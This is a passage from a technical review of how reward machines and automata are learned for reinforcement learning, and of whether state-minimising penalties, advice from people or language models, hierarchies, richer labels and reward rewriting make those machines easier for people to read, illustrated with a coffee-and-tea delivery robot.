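| MIT-AR (activities recorded by home sensors) | 57 | 36 | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| BootCompleted (families of malware) | 59 | 69 | 9.7 | 321.3 |
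| BatteryLow (families of malware) | 60 | 73 | 8.9 | 325.1 |

DISC did better than DFA-FT on four datasets and worse on the two malware datasets, where DFA-FT also beat a neural network. The malware sequences averaged more than 200 events, and DISC's machines used nearly all of the ten states allowed. Shvo and colleagues had found that ten states worked better than five on this data. The limit may therefore have reduced DISC's accuracy, though they did not report results with a higher one.

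The comparison provides little evidence about smallest consistent automata. Shvo and colleagues describe DFA-FT as maximising accuracy on the training data first and minimising states second, but it merges very little. It starts with a tree of the training sequences, then merges all branches that lead only to sequences with the label into one state and all branches that lead only to other sequences into another. Every remaining node keeps its own state. A smallest consistent automaton could be far smaller, and might predict better or worse.

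DISC's machines also need not be consistent with the data, because the solver can allow some errors to reduce the number of transitions. This makes sense when the data are noisy. When rewards are exact, however, the resulting machine could contradict rewards the agent has received, so a reward learner would normally make consistency a hard constraint and apply the penalties only to consistent machines.

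A small DFA is also not always enough to explain one of DISC's answers. The DFAs for different labels can contradict each other, so DISC combines their outputs using estimates of how reliable each one is. On MIT-AR, the average DFA had three states and fewer than two transitions between them. But there were 14 activities, so understanding why DISC chose "preparing dinner" might require looking at 14 diagrams and a set of probabilities.

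Shvo and colleagues left a detailed study of how well people understand the automata to a separate paper. They cautiously wrote that a five-state malware DFA "may be more interpretable" than a ten-state one, and considered their example diagrams best suited to experts in each subject. Three years later, Lutz and colleagues cited this work to support their claim that DFAs are easy to understand "even for nonexperts".

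### Three penalties for a tidier drawing

Lutz and colleagues adapted DISC's penalties specifically to make automata more readable. In the notation used earlier for the SAT encoding, d(q, a, q′) is 1 if event a moves the machine from state q to state q′, and 0 otherwise. Each of their three terms has a weight that the user chooses:

- **Sink states:** w₁ × Σ (1 − d(q, a, sink)), summed over all states q and events a. A hard constraint first creates a sink, which is a rejecting state that the machine can never leave. The term then counts every transition that leads anywhere else.
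- **Self-loops:** w₂ × Σ d(q, a, q′), summed over all events a and all pairs of different states q and q′. This counts the transitions that leave a state, as DISC's transition penalty does.
- **Parallel edges:** w₃ × Σ e(q, q′), summed over all pairs of states, including a state paired with itself. Here e(q, q′) is 1 if at least one event leads from q to q′, so several events that share an arrow count only once.

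The self-loop term makes a drawing less cluttered because these drawings conventionally omit self-loops. This convention is risky for reward machines, which put rewards on transitions. The one-state machine that fitted the first two drink traces gives a reward of 1 for every office visit, and all its transitions are self-loops. Its self-loop penalty is zero, and its drawing would be a single circle with no reward shown.

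For the drink task, the sink can be the "done" state, where every event earns 0. The table compares the machine that merges the two carrying states with the one that keeps them separate. All weights are 1. The middle column shows the merged machine when the learner must use exactly four states, which leaves one extra state that no event leads to. The extra state's transitions are chosen to add as little penalty as possible.

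| Term | Merged, three states | Merged, one state unused | Separate, four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink states | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Self-loops | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel edges | 5 | 6 | 8 |

For the self-loop term, the merged machine leaves a state when the robot picks up coffee, picks up tea or makes a delivery. The separate machine needs two delivery transitions, one from each carrying state. All three terms favour the merged machine even when the learner can use a fourth state without penalty, so a learner that used these terms would leave that state unused rather than use it to track tea separately.

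This would happen in any task. Merging equivalent states keeps one row of the transition table for each group and discards the others. In a row that remains, a transition to another member of the group becomes a self-loop, and transitions to several equivalent states share an arrow. Transitions to the sink still lead there. Merging therefore can't increase any of the three terms, so a learner can't lower them by keeping equivalent states separate. The same is true of both of DISC's penalties.

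A penalty could separate coffee from tea if it considered the names of events. For example, a designer could forbid arrows with different events from entering the same state, ignoring self-loops. Coffee and tea would then have to lead to different states, and the smallest machine that fitted the five traces used earlier would have four states. But with ten kinds of drink, the rule would require ten carrying states, whether or not anyone wanted them.

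### What the penalties do when data are scarce

The penalties have more influence when several machines that behave differently fit the data. For example, picking the neatest of Lutz and colleagues' four automata also determines what counts as an anomaly.

The drink task shows how serious this can be. As before, 3,888 three-state machines fit the five traces. Suppose that a learner uses one of the terms to choose among them, and that any reward missing from the data is 0.

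| Term | Machine with the lowest penalty | Its penalty | Penalty of the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loops | the correct machine | 3 | 3 |
| Sink states | an empty-handed office visit or a second drink leads to "done" | 2 | 5 |
| Parallel edges | any event leads from "start" to "carrying", and any event leads from there to "done" | 3 | 5 |

The self-loop term selects the correct machine because most events in this task change nothing. The sink term selects a machine in which a robot that visits the office too early can never earn a reward. Two machines tie for the lowest parallel-edge penalty, and in both a robot can earn a reward by visiting the office twice without a drink. Adding the three terms with equal weights doesn't help, because the correct machine then has a total penalty of 13 and three incorrect ones have 12.

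More traces would eventually expose these faults. Until then, a reviewer would have a neat diagram of the wrong task, and might find it more convincing because it is neat. A designer who uses such a penalty should check the entries that the data don't determine, because the penalty determined those instead.

### Rules about structure

Some learners restrict the form of the machine with hard constraints, usually to make the search faster or to build in something the designer already knows. The best documented is the non-stuttering constraint in the 2025 method of Shehab and colleagues. If an event moves the machine into a state, repeating that event immediately must keep it there. This suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long each stage lasts.

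With the constraint, the search requires much less computation, because the learner can shorten runs of repeated events and discard the duplicates this creates. On a task of patrolling four rooms, the number of pairs of event sequences that had to lead to different states fell from 168,341 to 7,264. The SAT solver took less than one second instead of about seven, and the time needed to write out its constraints fell even more. Shehab and colleagues still recovered the true machine. They did not present the constraint as an aid to readers, although it might be one, since a reader could skip over repeated events.

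Non-stuttering is the wrong constraint if duration matters, as in Xu and colleagues' driving task, where the machine had to distinguish one unit of waiting from two. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 method makes it optional, for use when the designer knows it holds. Their anchoring constraint, which fixes the label of one place in advance, only removes duplicate solutions that differ in their names, so it doesn't affect what a reader sees.

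Another possible rule is that the machine must be acyclic, meaning it can never return to a state it has left. This rule would have prevented the mistaken merger of "start" and "done", which relied on returning to "start" after each delivery. But it would be useless for the warehouse task in Shehab and colleagues' 2026 paper, where the robot has to keep repeating its round of pickups and drop-offs.

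The table shows how many of the 3,888 machines remain under each rule and gives one mistake that each rule still allows. The correct machine satisfies all three rules.

| Rule | Machines left | A mistake that is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| One state is a sink with no rewards | 108 | an empty-handed office visit counts as picking up a drink |
| The machine is acyclic | 96 | an empty-handed office visit counts as picking up a drink |
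| The machine is non-stuttering | 32 | picking up tea after a delivery makes a second reward possible |

A learner can also reserve states for particular outcomes. ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, reserves separate states for success and failure. This would have helped in the block-stacking task where the smallest machine used one state for both, provided the learner knew which sequences had succeeded. Readers learn something important from the separate states, but ISA has them because the task is defined by success and failure. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues analysed their restrictions, they looked at how well the program learned automata.

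The merged machine satisfies all of these rules, so none of them separates coffee from tea. Fixing known transitions does separate them. Suppose the designer specifies that coffee leads from "start" to state 2 and tea leads from "start" to state 3. Both states must give a reward of 1 at the office, so neither can be "start" or the state after a delivery. The smallest machine that fits the five traces now has four states, two of them for carrying drinks. Shvo and colleagues note that designers can add such constraints to DISC to include what they know about a task. The learner can still minimise states, but someone has to know in advance which stages readers will want to see.

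### Measuring the readers instead

All these penalties rely on the designer's guess about what makes a machine readable. Lage and colleagues' 2018 method estimates the prior from people's responses instead. They define a model's readability score as a fixed maximum time minus the average time people take to predict the model's output, so faster predictions mean a higher score. The method has three steps:

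1. Train a large and varied collection of models, and keep those that are accurate enough. No people are needed for this step.
2. Ask people to predict the outputs of one model, and record how long they take.
3. Use the results to estimate response times for similar models, choose a promising one to test next, and repeat.

Testing all 500 decision trees for each dataset on people would have been impractical, so the third step selected only ten to test in each run. When choosing the next tree, the program considered both each tree's estimated response time and how uncertain that estimate was, so that it also tried unfamiliar kinds of tree.

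The participants were machine learning researchers, who answered eight questions about each tree. Their response times fell during the run. Practice seems to explain little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The method found a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on a mushroom dataset, and one that used the fewest features on census data. Lage and colleagues conclude that different measures of simplicity matter for different datasets.

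The final trees were about as quick to use as the best of those chosen by standard measures of simplicity, but nobody had to know beforehand which measure to use. In simulations, a model that was best by one measure could rank poorly by another, and applying the right measure to a few examples often worked better than applying the wrong one to many. If the same is true of automata, a small study with readers could be more useful than an exact count of states or arrows.

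The score depends only on speed, so a machine that people read quickly but incorrectly could still do well. That would be dangerous for reward automata because people readily approve faulty specifications. The method also needs patient readers. In a pilot study with online workers, response times varied so much between people that the search wasn't worth the cost. Lage and colleagues recommend testing the people who will actually use the model.

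They used only decision trees when testing the method on people, but also used neural networks in simulation. Applying the method to reward automata looks feasible. The collection could consist of consistent machines, which a solver can list. The designer would need a way to measure how similar two machines are. The collection would also have to include machines with more than the minimum number of states, because otherwise readers would never see a separate state for tea.

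The result would depend on the readers' task. Lage and colleagues point out that other tasks, such as finding errors, could replace prediction. If people had to predict rewards, the merged drink machine might well score better because it has fewer rows to search. If they had to halve the reward for tea, the four-state machine would probably score better because they would have to change only one cell. A score based on readers could therefore favour either machine, whereas the penalties on transitions always favour the merged one.

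## Can people or language models supply the states?

People and language models can supply information about subtasks, but most learners that accept it use it to speed up training and still return the smallest machine that fits. If an adviser draws separate states for coffee and tea, such a learner will still merge them. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, describe work on reward machines as focused on efficient learning rather than on how people could specify the structure. Two partial exceptions are a tool that lets an analyst veto merges and language models that write the whole machine with a description of each state.

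### Advice about where rewards can occur

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvisoRL, a version of JIRP that takes advice as one or more DFAs. If an advice DFA rejects a sequence of events, the last event must not earn a positive reward. If it accepts the sequence, the last event may earn one but doesn't have to. The adviser therefore doesn't have to specify reward values.

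AdvisoRL adds the advice to JIRP's SAT formula. For every machine state q and advice state p, a new variable y(q, p) is true if some sequence leads the machine to q and the advice DFA to p. Three constraints connect the two machines:

1. The variable y is true for the pair of start states.
2. If y(q, p) is true, and an event leads from q to q′ in the machine and from p to p′ in the advice, then y(q′, p′) is true.
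3. If y(q, p) is true, and an event leads from p to a rejecting advice state, then the machine gives no positive reward for that event in q.

The constraints cover every sequence, including those the agent has never tried. For the drink task, suppose the advice DFA has the states "start", "carrying coffee", "carrying tea", "just delivered" and "finished", and accepts only sequences that end with the first delivery. The learner then needs three states straight away, whereas one was enough for the first two traces without advice. For all five traces, the advice reduces the number of tied three-state machines from 3,888 to 13. One is correct, and the other 12 withhold rewards the robot has earned, for example after it visits the office too early, because the advice limits rewards but doesn't require any.

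In one of Neider and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to visit three places in a set order, returning to the first before going to the last. Over 30 runs, it learned the task in a median of 454,500 training steps without advice and 142,500 with complete advice. Complete advice also cut the time spent inferring machines from 149 seconds to half a second. Advice that named only the final place made inference slower than no advice did, though the agent still needed fewer steps.

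If the agent earns a positive reward for a sequence that an advice DFA rejects, AdvisoRL discards the whole DFA, including any correct parts, and searches again. A cautious adviser might therefore provide several small DFAs instead of a large one. In the experiments, AdvisoRL quickly eliminated incorrect advice, and with long enough episodes it is guaranteed to reach optimal behaviour whatever the advice.

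### A state that rewards would never reveal

Advice can sometimes add a state that no amount of reward data would. In another experiment, a taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B, and the reward came when the passenger was at B. The smallest machine only detected that event. It had no state for "passenger picked up", because the passenger could not reach B without being picked up.

Neider and colleagues then advised that no reward was possible until the taxi had been at A with no passenger waiting there, which happens just after the pickup. The learned machine could not reward any sequence without that event, even though such a sequence could never earn the reward in practice, so it needed a state to record the pickup. Of the six sets of advice they tried, including an empty set, only this one and a fuller version of it led to the best possible reward.

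The same approach should work for the locked-room task, where the smallest reward machine had no state for the key. If collecting the key counts as an event, advice that this event must precede any reward would add the missing state.

### Why coffee and tea still merge

The states for carrying coffee and carrying tea are a harder case because they give the same rewards on every sequence, including sequences that cannot occur. AdvisoRL's constraints concern only rewards, so if the four-state drink machine satisfies them, the three-state machine does too, and AdvisoRL returns the smaller one. All 13 machines in the example have a single carrying state, although the advice DFA has two.

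The adviser would have to say something about memory, such as "remember which drink the robot picked up first". To respect this, the learner needs a constraint on states:

for every machine state q, y(q, carrying coffee) and y(q, carrying tea) are not both true.

AdvisoRL doesn't include this constraint, but it already has the necessary variables. The learner can still look for the smallest machine, but only among those that obey the rule. The table shows the effect on the five drink traces.

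| Information | Fewest states | Machines tied | Carrying states |
|---|---|---|---|
| traces only | 3 | 3,888 | 1 |
| traces and advice about rewards | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| traces, advice about rewards and the memory rule | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Such a rule can't stop the search from finding a machine, because combining the true machine with the advice DFA always produces one that obeys the rule. Each state of the combined machine records the current state of the true machine and the current state of the DFA.

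But AdvisoRL's protection against bad advice would no longer work. Splitting a state doesn't change any rewards, so no trace can contradict a request for separate states, and only people can judge whether the extra states are worth having. If an adviser asked for states that record which door the robot had used, those states would stay in the machine permanently, even if no reader cared about the door.

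### A language model as the adviser

LARL-RM replaces the human adviser with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on simulated driving. Their program builds the advice in stages:

1. It asks the model to act as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps of a manoeuvre, such as turning right.
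2. It asks the model to match those steps to events and actions that the agent can recognise.
3. It asks for states and transitions, and assembles them into a DFA.

The program then adds the DFA to the SAT formula the same way AdvisoRL adds advice. If a rewarded trace contradicts the DFA, the program adds the trace's events to the prompt and requests a new DFA. After a fixed number of queries, it stops requesting DFAs and learns without advice. The proof that LARL-RM reaches optimal behaviour treats the language model as an adversary, so it doesn't depend on good answers.

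LARL-RM learned about 30% faster than the same method without advice. In one task, the car could take any route to its destination, but the language model's first DFA required it to pass through a particular intersection. A counterexample exposed the mistake, and the model's next DFA did not include the requirement. When the researchers turned off this correction step, wrong advice could make learning slower than no advice. The researchers did not test whether the advice or the learned machines were easy to read. Because LARL-RM still looks for the smallest machine, it would merge coffee and tea just as AdvisoRL does.

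*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) queries a language model about sequences instead of states. The paper found that models were better at answering simple questions about a task than at writing a whole DFA, which came out with "seemingly random structure". The learner finds two of the smallest DFAs that fit the examples so far, picks a sequence that only one of them accepts, and asks the model whether that sequence is acceptable. The model can answer yes, no or unsure, and the learner ignores "unsure".

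L*LM also uses demonstrations. In the experiment, a robot had to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and if it got wet it had to dry off first. A robot that slipped into water and then made a detour to a drying tile gave a clue to the last rule. L*LM looks for labels that would make such behaviour less surprising, and ranks each DFA D by a score to be minimised:

−log P(demonstrations | D) + λ × size(D)

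Here P is the probability of the demonstrations if the robot is trying to satisfy D, and λ sets the weight given to size.

Without the language model, the search never found a DFA that scored as well as the true one. The search did better with more questions to the model, and many runs recovered the true DFA exactly. Forcing the model to answer yes or no made the results worse, partly because invented answers led to unnecessarily large DFAs. The model's reasoning was also unreliable. In one exchange in the paper, it answered yes four times, each time citing only one of the task's three rules, although a sequence had to satisfy all of them.

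Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wanted to use fewer demonstrations and to obtain a precise specification that a computer could verify. The language model judges sequences, so it cannot specify that two states should be separate. If it accepts both coffee and tea deliveries, the smallest DFA will treat them alike.

### Templates chosen in advance

People can also supply the kinds of statement that a task description may contain. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) starts with templates for temporal logic formulas, such as "this must happen before that". The learner fills in the events and weighs each formula by its prior probability and by how well it explains the demonstrations.

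Suppose someone shows the robot three times how to fetch coffee and take it to the office. Two candidate formulas are "visit the office" and "fetch coffee, then visit the office". The prior might favour the shorter formula by 4 to 1. If a person who only had to visit the office would fetch coffee first a quarter of the time, each demonstration favours the longer formula by 4 to 1, and all three together favour it by 64 to 1, so it ends up ahead by 16 to 1. By contrast, the smallest DFA that accepts all three demonstrations has one state and accepts everything.

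A template prior can therefore keep a stage that minimizing the number of states would remove. But it can express only what the templates allow. If each template concerns single events, and the formula can join templates only with "and", it can't express "coffee or tea". A formula also has no states of its own, and a program that converts it into a minimal automaton will merge equivalent stages again.

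### An analyst who vetoes merges

In interactive state merging, a person can keep two states separate without giving a formal reason. *Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) describes a program that does this. Like JIRP's state-merging version, it starts from a tree of the recorded sequences, but it ranks the possible merges by how much evidence supports them. At each step, the analyst sees a drawing of the current machine and the ranked list, and can choose a merge, undo one, force one, or add a constraint on later merges. An analyst who always chooses the top suggestion gets the same machine as the automatic version.

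In the paper's one worked example, the automatic version learned the wrong machine from 1,000 sequences after making two merges with an evidence score of zero. An analyst who noticed the first of these merges could recover the correct machine by setting a minimum score of 10, restarting, and accepting all the remaining suggestions.

This example shows how to prevent a mistaken merge, but the analyst only needed to know that the evidence was weak. The automatic version gives the same result once someone knows to set the same minimum score. Hammerschmidt and colleagues had not yet formally measured the benefits of interaction and ran no test with readers.

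For the drink robot, the tree starts with separate states after "coffee" and "tea". The analyst could add a constraint that these two must never merge, and let the program decide the other merges. The result would still fit every trace. But the analyst has to decide this while looking at the tree, and a real tree could have thousands of states. They would also have to overrule a merge that plenty of evidence supports.

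### Machines written by language models

A language model can write a reward machine directly from a description of the task, without any traces. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the machine, the code that detects its events, and a plain-language instruction for each state. A second model criticises each draft, and a person can intervene. The agent receives the current state's instruction as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can reuse what it learned for "pick up a red key" to pick up a blue one.

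The instructions help the agent, and they might help readers too. But the prompt also requires "the fewest states and transitions possible", and the critic has to check for this. The preference for small machines is now an instruction in English, which no solver enforces. For the drink task, a model could plausibly return either version.

The generated machines worked well for training agents. On three long puzzles involving keys and locked doors, agents with one earned nearly the maximum reward, while every rival method failed. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. An agent trained on two tasks also completed a new one made up of familiar steps.

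None of this directly tests whether an instruction accurately describes its state. An agent can learn from inaccurate instructions as long as each state has a different one, because they then work as arbitrary labels. Success on the new task is better evidence, since the agent had to rely on similar instructions meaning similar things, but it was a single demonstration.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had another language model judge the machines and code that various open models wrote for 1,000 tasks. Larger models were correct more often. A separate analysis found that instructions for the start, middle and end of tasks formed distinct groups, but an instruction can sound like the middle of a task and still be attached to the wrong state. The researchers say the machines are interpretable and easy to modify in practice, but they don't report testing this with readers.

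*RM-VLM* compares generated machines with ones written by experts. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, wrote machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine accepted the same shortest successful sequences as the expert's, up to 15 steps. The other six machines were malformed in ways a program could detect, such as one event leading to two different states. When the model received the experts' list of events, all 120 machines matched if it wrote a separate machine for each independent part of the task, and 87 matched if it had to write a single machine for the whole task.

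These results are far better than the random-looking structures that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues saw in early 2024. However, the test compares only behaviour, so a machine would pass whether it merged coffee and tea or separated them. The states had numbers, so there were no names to check. The agents in the main experiments also trained with the experts' machines, not the generated ones.

Some of the experts' machines had states that the rewards didn't require. In a robot task with a locked drawer, an extra state recorded that the drawer was unlocked. This state helped the program reject false reports from its image recogniser, because a locked drawer cannot be open. A designer may therefore have a reason to keep a state that minimisation would remove, even if no one reads the machine.

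### When a plausible name hides an error

A good name can make a faulty state look correct. In one of the puzzles involving a key, GPT-4o's first machine had no transition for dropping the key. Once the agent had picked up the key, the machine would have stayed in a state that any reader would call "has the key", even after the agent dropped it. A person spotted the omission, and the model added the transition.

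The names of events can mislead in the same way. As Li and colleagues point out, a reward machine's symbols have no meaning in an environment until a labelling function connects them to what the agent observes. In another of the ARM-FM puzzles, the event "entered_goal_room" is true whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. That may be right for one layout, but if the goal room were on the right, the event would still have the same name, and someone who read only the diagram would miss the error because the diagram doesn't show the code.

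The machine printed for the Minecraft-like task has a more obvious fault. In its transitions, stone moves the agent from the second state to the third, but its list of rewards puts the reward for stone on a move from the first state to the second. The rewards for iron and the diamond have the same problem. Taken literally, the machine rewards only wood. The agent did learn the whole task, so the program that trained it presumably treated these entries differently. Event names like "get_wood" and "get_stone" make the intended sequence so clear that a reader could easily miss the mismatch.

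Language models make similar mistakes in other formal languages. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in only 24.8% of its attempts to write planning problems in a standard notation. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that up to 26.6% of attempts in TLA+, a language for describing software systems, were well formed, but only 8.6% were semantically correct. These tasks were harder than the short ones in *RM-VLM*, so the figures don't predict how often a reward machine will be wrong. They do show that correct form is weak evidence of correct meaning, which is especially important because people tend to approve faulty specifications.

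Testing the rewards can't catch every misnamed state. If someone swaps the names of the two carrying states in the drink machine, its rewards stay the same on every sequence. But a person who then halves the reward in the row marked "carrying tea" will halve the reward for coffee.

A program could catch this by treating each name as a claim about the past. "Carrying tea" means that the robot picked up tea before any other drink and has not yet made a delivery. Someone can write that claim as a small automaton, and the program can list which of the automaton's states occur together with each state of the machine, much as AdvisoRL's y variables do. If the machine is ever in "carrying tea" when the claim is false, the name is wrong.

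## Do hierarchy, richer labels or rewriting after learning help readers?

Hierarchies, richer labels and rewriting can all make a reward automaton look simpler, but the researchers who proposed them didn't test whether people read the results faster or more accurately. These methods also change which machine is smallest, because the number of states depends on the notation. For example, minimising an ordinary reward machine merges the coffee and tea states, but minimising a hierarchy can keep them separate.

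### Machines that call other machines

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let one reward machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. For the drink robot, a designer could write a "deliver coffee" machine, a "deliver tea" machine and a main machine, called the root. The root has only two states, "start" and "done", and two arrows between them, one that calls "deliver coffee" and one that calls "deliver tea". Each called machine has three states: waiting for its drink, waiting for the office, and accepting.

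The events coffee and office would run as follows:

1. A call can begin only if the current event satisfies the called machine's first transition. Coffee therefore starts "deliver coffee" and not "deliver tea".
2. The program adds the call to a stack, which is a list of unfinished calls. The entry records which machine to return to and which state to enter there.
3. The office event takes "deliver coffee" to its accepting state. The program removes the call from the stack, and the root moves to "done".

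A call can also have a context, a condition that must hold when the call begins. Contexts resolve cases where the first events of two machines occur in the same step. No machine may call itself, even indirectly, and a failure in any called machine fails the whole task.

### What flattening does to the number of states

Every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, one without calls. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove this by copying the called machine into its caller once for each call. The caller's states before and after the call serve as the copy's start and accepting states, so each call adds two fewer states than the called machine has when flat.

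In the drink example, the root has two states and each call adds one. The result is the original four-state machine, with separate states for carrying coffee and carrying tea. Minimising it gives the three-state machine.

The table compares this example with two tasks from the paper's Minecraft-like world and an artificial case from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' proof. "Milk bucket" requires the bucket subtask, then one more event. "Book" requires paper and leather in either order, then one more event. In the artificial case, each machine calls the one below it twice.

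| Task | States in the root | States in all machines | States in the smallest flat machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink delivery | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Milk bucket | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Book | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Ten levels, two calls each | 3 | 30 | 1,025 |

With h levels, the artificial hierarchy has 3h states, while its flat version has 2^h + 1 states that can't be merged. But in the other three tasks, the hierarchy has more states in total than the flat machine. It looks smaller only if the reader can ignore the machines it calls.

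Flattening the hierarchy for "book" gives nine states, two of which are equivalent. In one, the agent has made paper and started on leather, and in the other it has made leather and started on paper. The same event must come next in both, so the smallest flat machine merges them, while the hierarchy keeps them separate. Changing only the last step of making paper therefore takes one edit in the hierarchy, but in the smallest flat machine the editor has to split the merged state first, as with halving the reward for tea.

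### Who decides what the machines are

LHRM, the method that learns these hierarchies, needs a list of tasks and their levels. It begins with level 1, where machines call no others, and moves up once the agent does well enough on the current level. Each new machine can call any machine learned at a lower level. For each task, LHRM starts with three states (start, success and failure) and adds another only when no machine with the current number of states fits the traces, so the root has the fewest states possible for a given limit on the complexity of its labels.

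Suppose a user lists "deliver coffee" and "deliver tea" at level 1 and "deliver a drink" at level 2. LHRM could learn the level 2 task by calling the two simpler machines instead of adding a "carrying" state. Minimising the root would keep coffee and tea separate, but only because the user defined them as separate tasks. If the user listed only "deliver a drink", LHRM would merge them.

LHRM learned the milk bucket hierarchy in 1.5 seconds, using the bucket machine it had already learned. The flat version took LHRM 3.2 seconds and JIRP 17.1 seconds. DeepSynth took 325.6 seconds and returned machines with about 13 states and 93 transitions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say these machines barely reflected the task's structure. The minimal machine was probably also the more readable one in this case. For "book", LHRM learned the hierarchy within a few minutes, but no method learned an informative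 flat machine within the two-hour limit.

None of this measures how well people read a hierarchy. To know what remains to be done, a reader must remember which call is in progress as well as the current state. In "book", when the paper machine finishes, the agent may still have to make leather or may have only the final event left. The closest evidence comes from experiments on composite states in software diagrams, where nesting helped some readers and hindered others.

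### Labels that say "all" and "any"

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) shortens reward machines by using richer labels. Its first-order reward machines can have labels such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint", whereas an ordinary reward machine has to list each checkpoint.

In a first-order machine, "any" reduces the number of arrows or of alternatives on an arrow, and "all" reduces the number of states. If an agent must visit two yellow checkpoints in any order and then a goal, an ordinary machine needs five states: none visited, only the first, only the second, both, and finished. With n checkpoints it needs 2^n + 1 states, which is 65 for six checkpoints. A first-order machine needs three states however many checkpoints there are.

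For three tasks in a grid with two yellow checkpoints, Ardon and colleagues compared the time taken by the search that found the correct machine.

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | none within the one-hour limit | 12.8 seconds |

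In the second task, both machines had the same number of states, so there was little to gain. In the third, the ordinary machine would have needed two more states and twice as many transitions. The machine that was learned for two yellow checkpoints also worked unchanged with four or six, and reusing it sped up the agent's learning.

The shorter drawing does not show some of the memory. To evaluate "all yellow checkpoints", the program keeps a list of everything observed since the machine entered its current state, and clears the list when the machine leaves that state. Evaluating "any" requires only the latest observation. The agent receives an extra yes-or-no input for each yellow checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it still has to distinguish up to 64 combinations.

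A reader who doesn't know when the list is cleared will predict some rewards wrongly. In the third task, for example, an agent that visits one yellow checkpoint, a blue one, the other yellow one, number 7 and then the goal gets no reward. It has visited everything on the list, but the first yellow visit doesn't count because it came before the blue one.

For the drink robot, an "any drink" label would make the merged machine easier to describe, since with ten kinds of drink it could replace a list of ten events. It wouldn't separate coffee from tea, though. It could also generalise too far. Ardon and colleagues' learner favours machines with fewer rules, so it might use "any drink" after seeing only coffee and tea, and the machine would then reward juice as well. A reviewer has to decide whether juice should be rewarded.

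Ardon and colleagues note that a hierarchy can't break down "all" or "any" into smaller machines, so hierarchies and first-order machines solve different problems. The researchers tested how well agents learned with first-order machines, but not how well people understood the labels.

### Simplifying the rewards

A designer can also rewrite the learner's output without changing the learner. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) does this for reward functions in general. The method searches among equivalent reward functions for one that is simpler to look at, and it only needs to query the original.

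Their notion of equivalence is potential shaping. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every situation s. The new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the initial situation, which the agent cannot influence. Shaping therefore never changes which of two policies is better, in any environment. In episodes of finite length, the potential must be zero at the end.

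Jenner and Gleave did not apply the method to automata, but the drink task shows what it would do. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0.5 while the robot carries a drink and 0 otherwise. The shaped machine gives 0.45 for picking up a drink, −0.05 for each further step carrying it, and 0.5 for delivering it. These rewards look arbitrary but favour the same behaviour as a single reward of 1 for delivery.

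To undo such shaping, the method looks for the potential that minimises one of two quantities. The first is the average size of the rewards, which favours reward functions that are mostly zero. The second is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones. Jenner and Gleave consider either property enough to make a reward function interpretable, but not required, and suggest letting users choose from several simplified versions.

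Jenner and Gleave judged success by eye, from heatmaps of a ten-by-ten grid and graphs of reward over time in a task of driving a car up a hill. When they deliberately shaped a simple reward, the method recovered something close to the original. In the grid, rewards learned from synthetic comparisons remained noisy, and rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true ones. In the driving task, the simplified graphs were clearer but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, in which case a reviewer would want to see it. They did not have participants read either the original or the simplified rewards.

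Potential shaping is a looser equivalence than the one used to merge states, because it changes the rewards for individual steps. A rewritten machine would therefore no longer match the recorded traces. It would help someone asking what behaviour the reward encourages, but mislead someone trying to predict the agent's next reward. Removing shaping also tends to remove distinctions between states. If coffee and tea had different potentials, the states for carrying each would give different rewards, and minimisation could merge them only after the shaping was removed.

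### Translating the machine into another notation

Translation can keep the rewards exactly the same while changing what people read. A regular expression describes a set of sequences using alternatives, written with a vertical bar, and repetition, written with a star for "zero or more times". For the drink task, writing c for coffee, t for tea and o for office, the sequences whose last event earns the reward are

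o\* (c | t) (c | t)\* o

The standard way to convert an automaton to a regular expression is to remove states one at a time and write longer labels on the remaining arrows. Removing "carrying" from the three-state machine leaves an arrow from "start" to "done" labelled (c | t)(c | t)\* o. The loop on "start" then adds o\* at the front. The four-state machine gives a longer expression with one branch for each drink, so conversion can keep subtasks separate until someone simplifies the result. In the worst case, the expression grows exponentially with the number of states. A machine with several reward values needs a separate expression for each value.

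In temporal logic, the same reward would have three conditions: the robot is in the office, it picked up a drink earlier, and it is not the case that it has already visited the office after picking up a drink. The third negates a group of conditions, which people found hard in the experiments on logical rules. Some automata cannot be translated into standard linear temporal logic. For example, one machine that fitted the early drink data rewarded every second office visit, and the logic cannot express this because it cannot distinguish odd numbers of visits from even ones.

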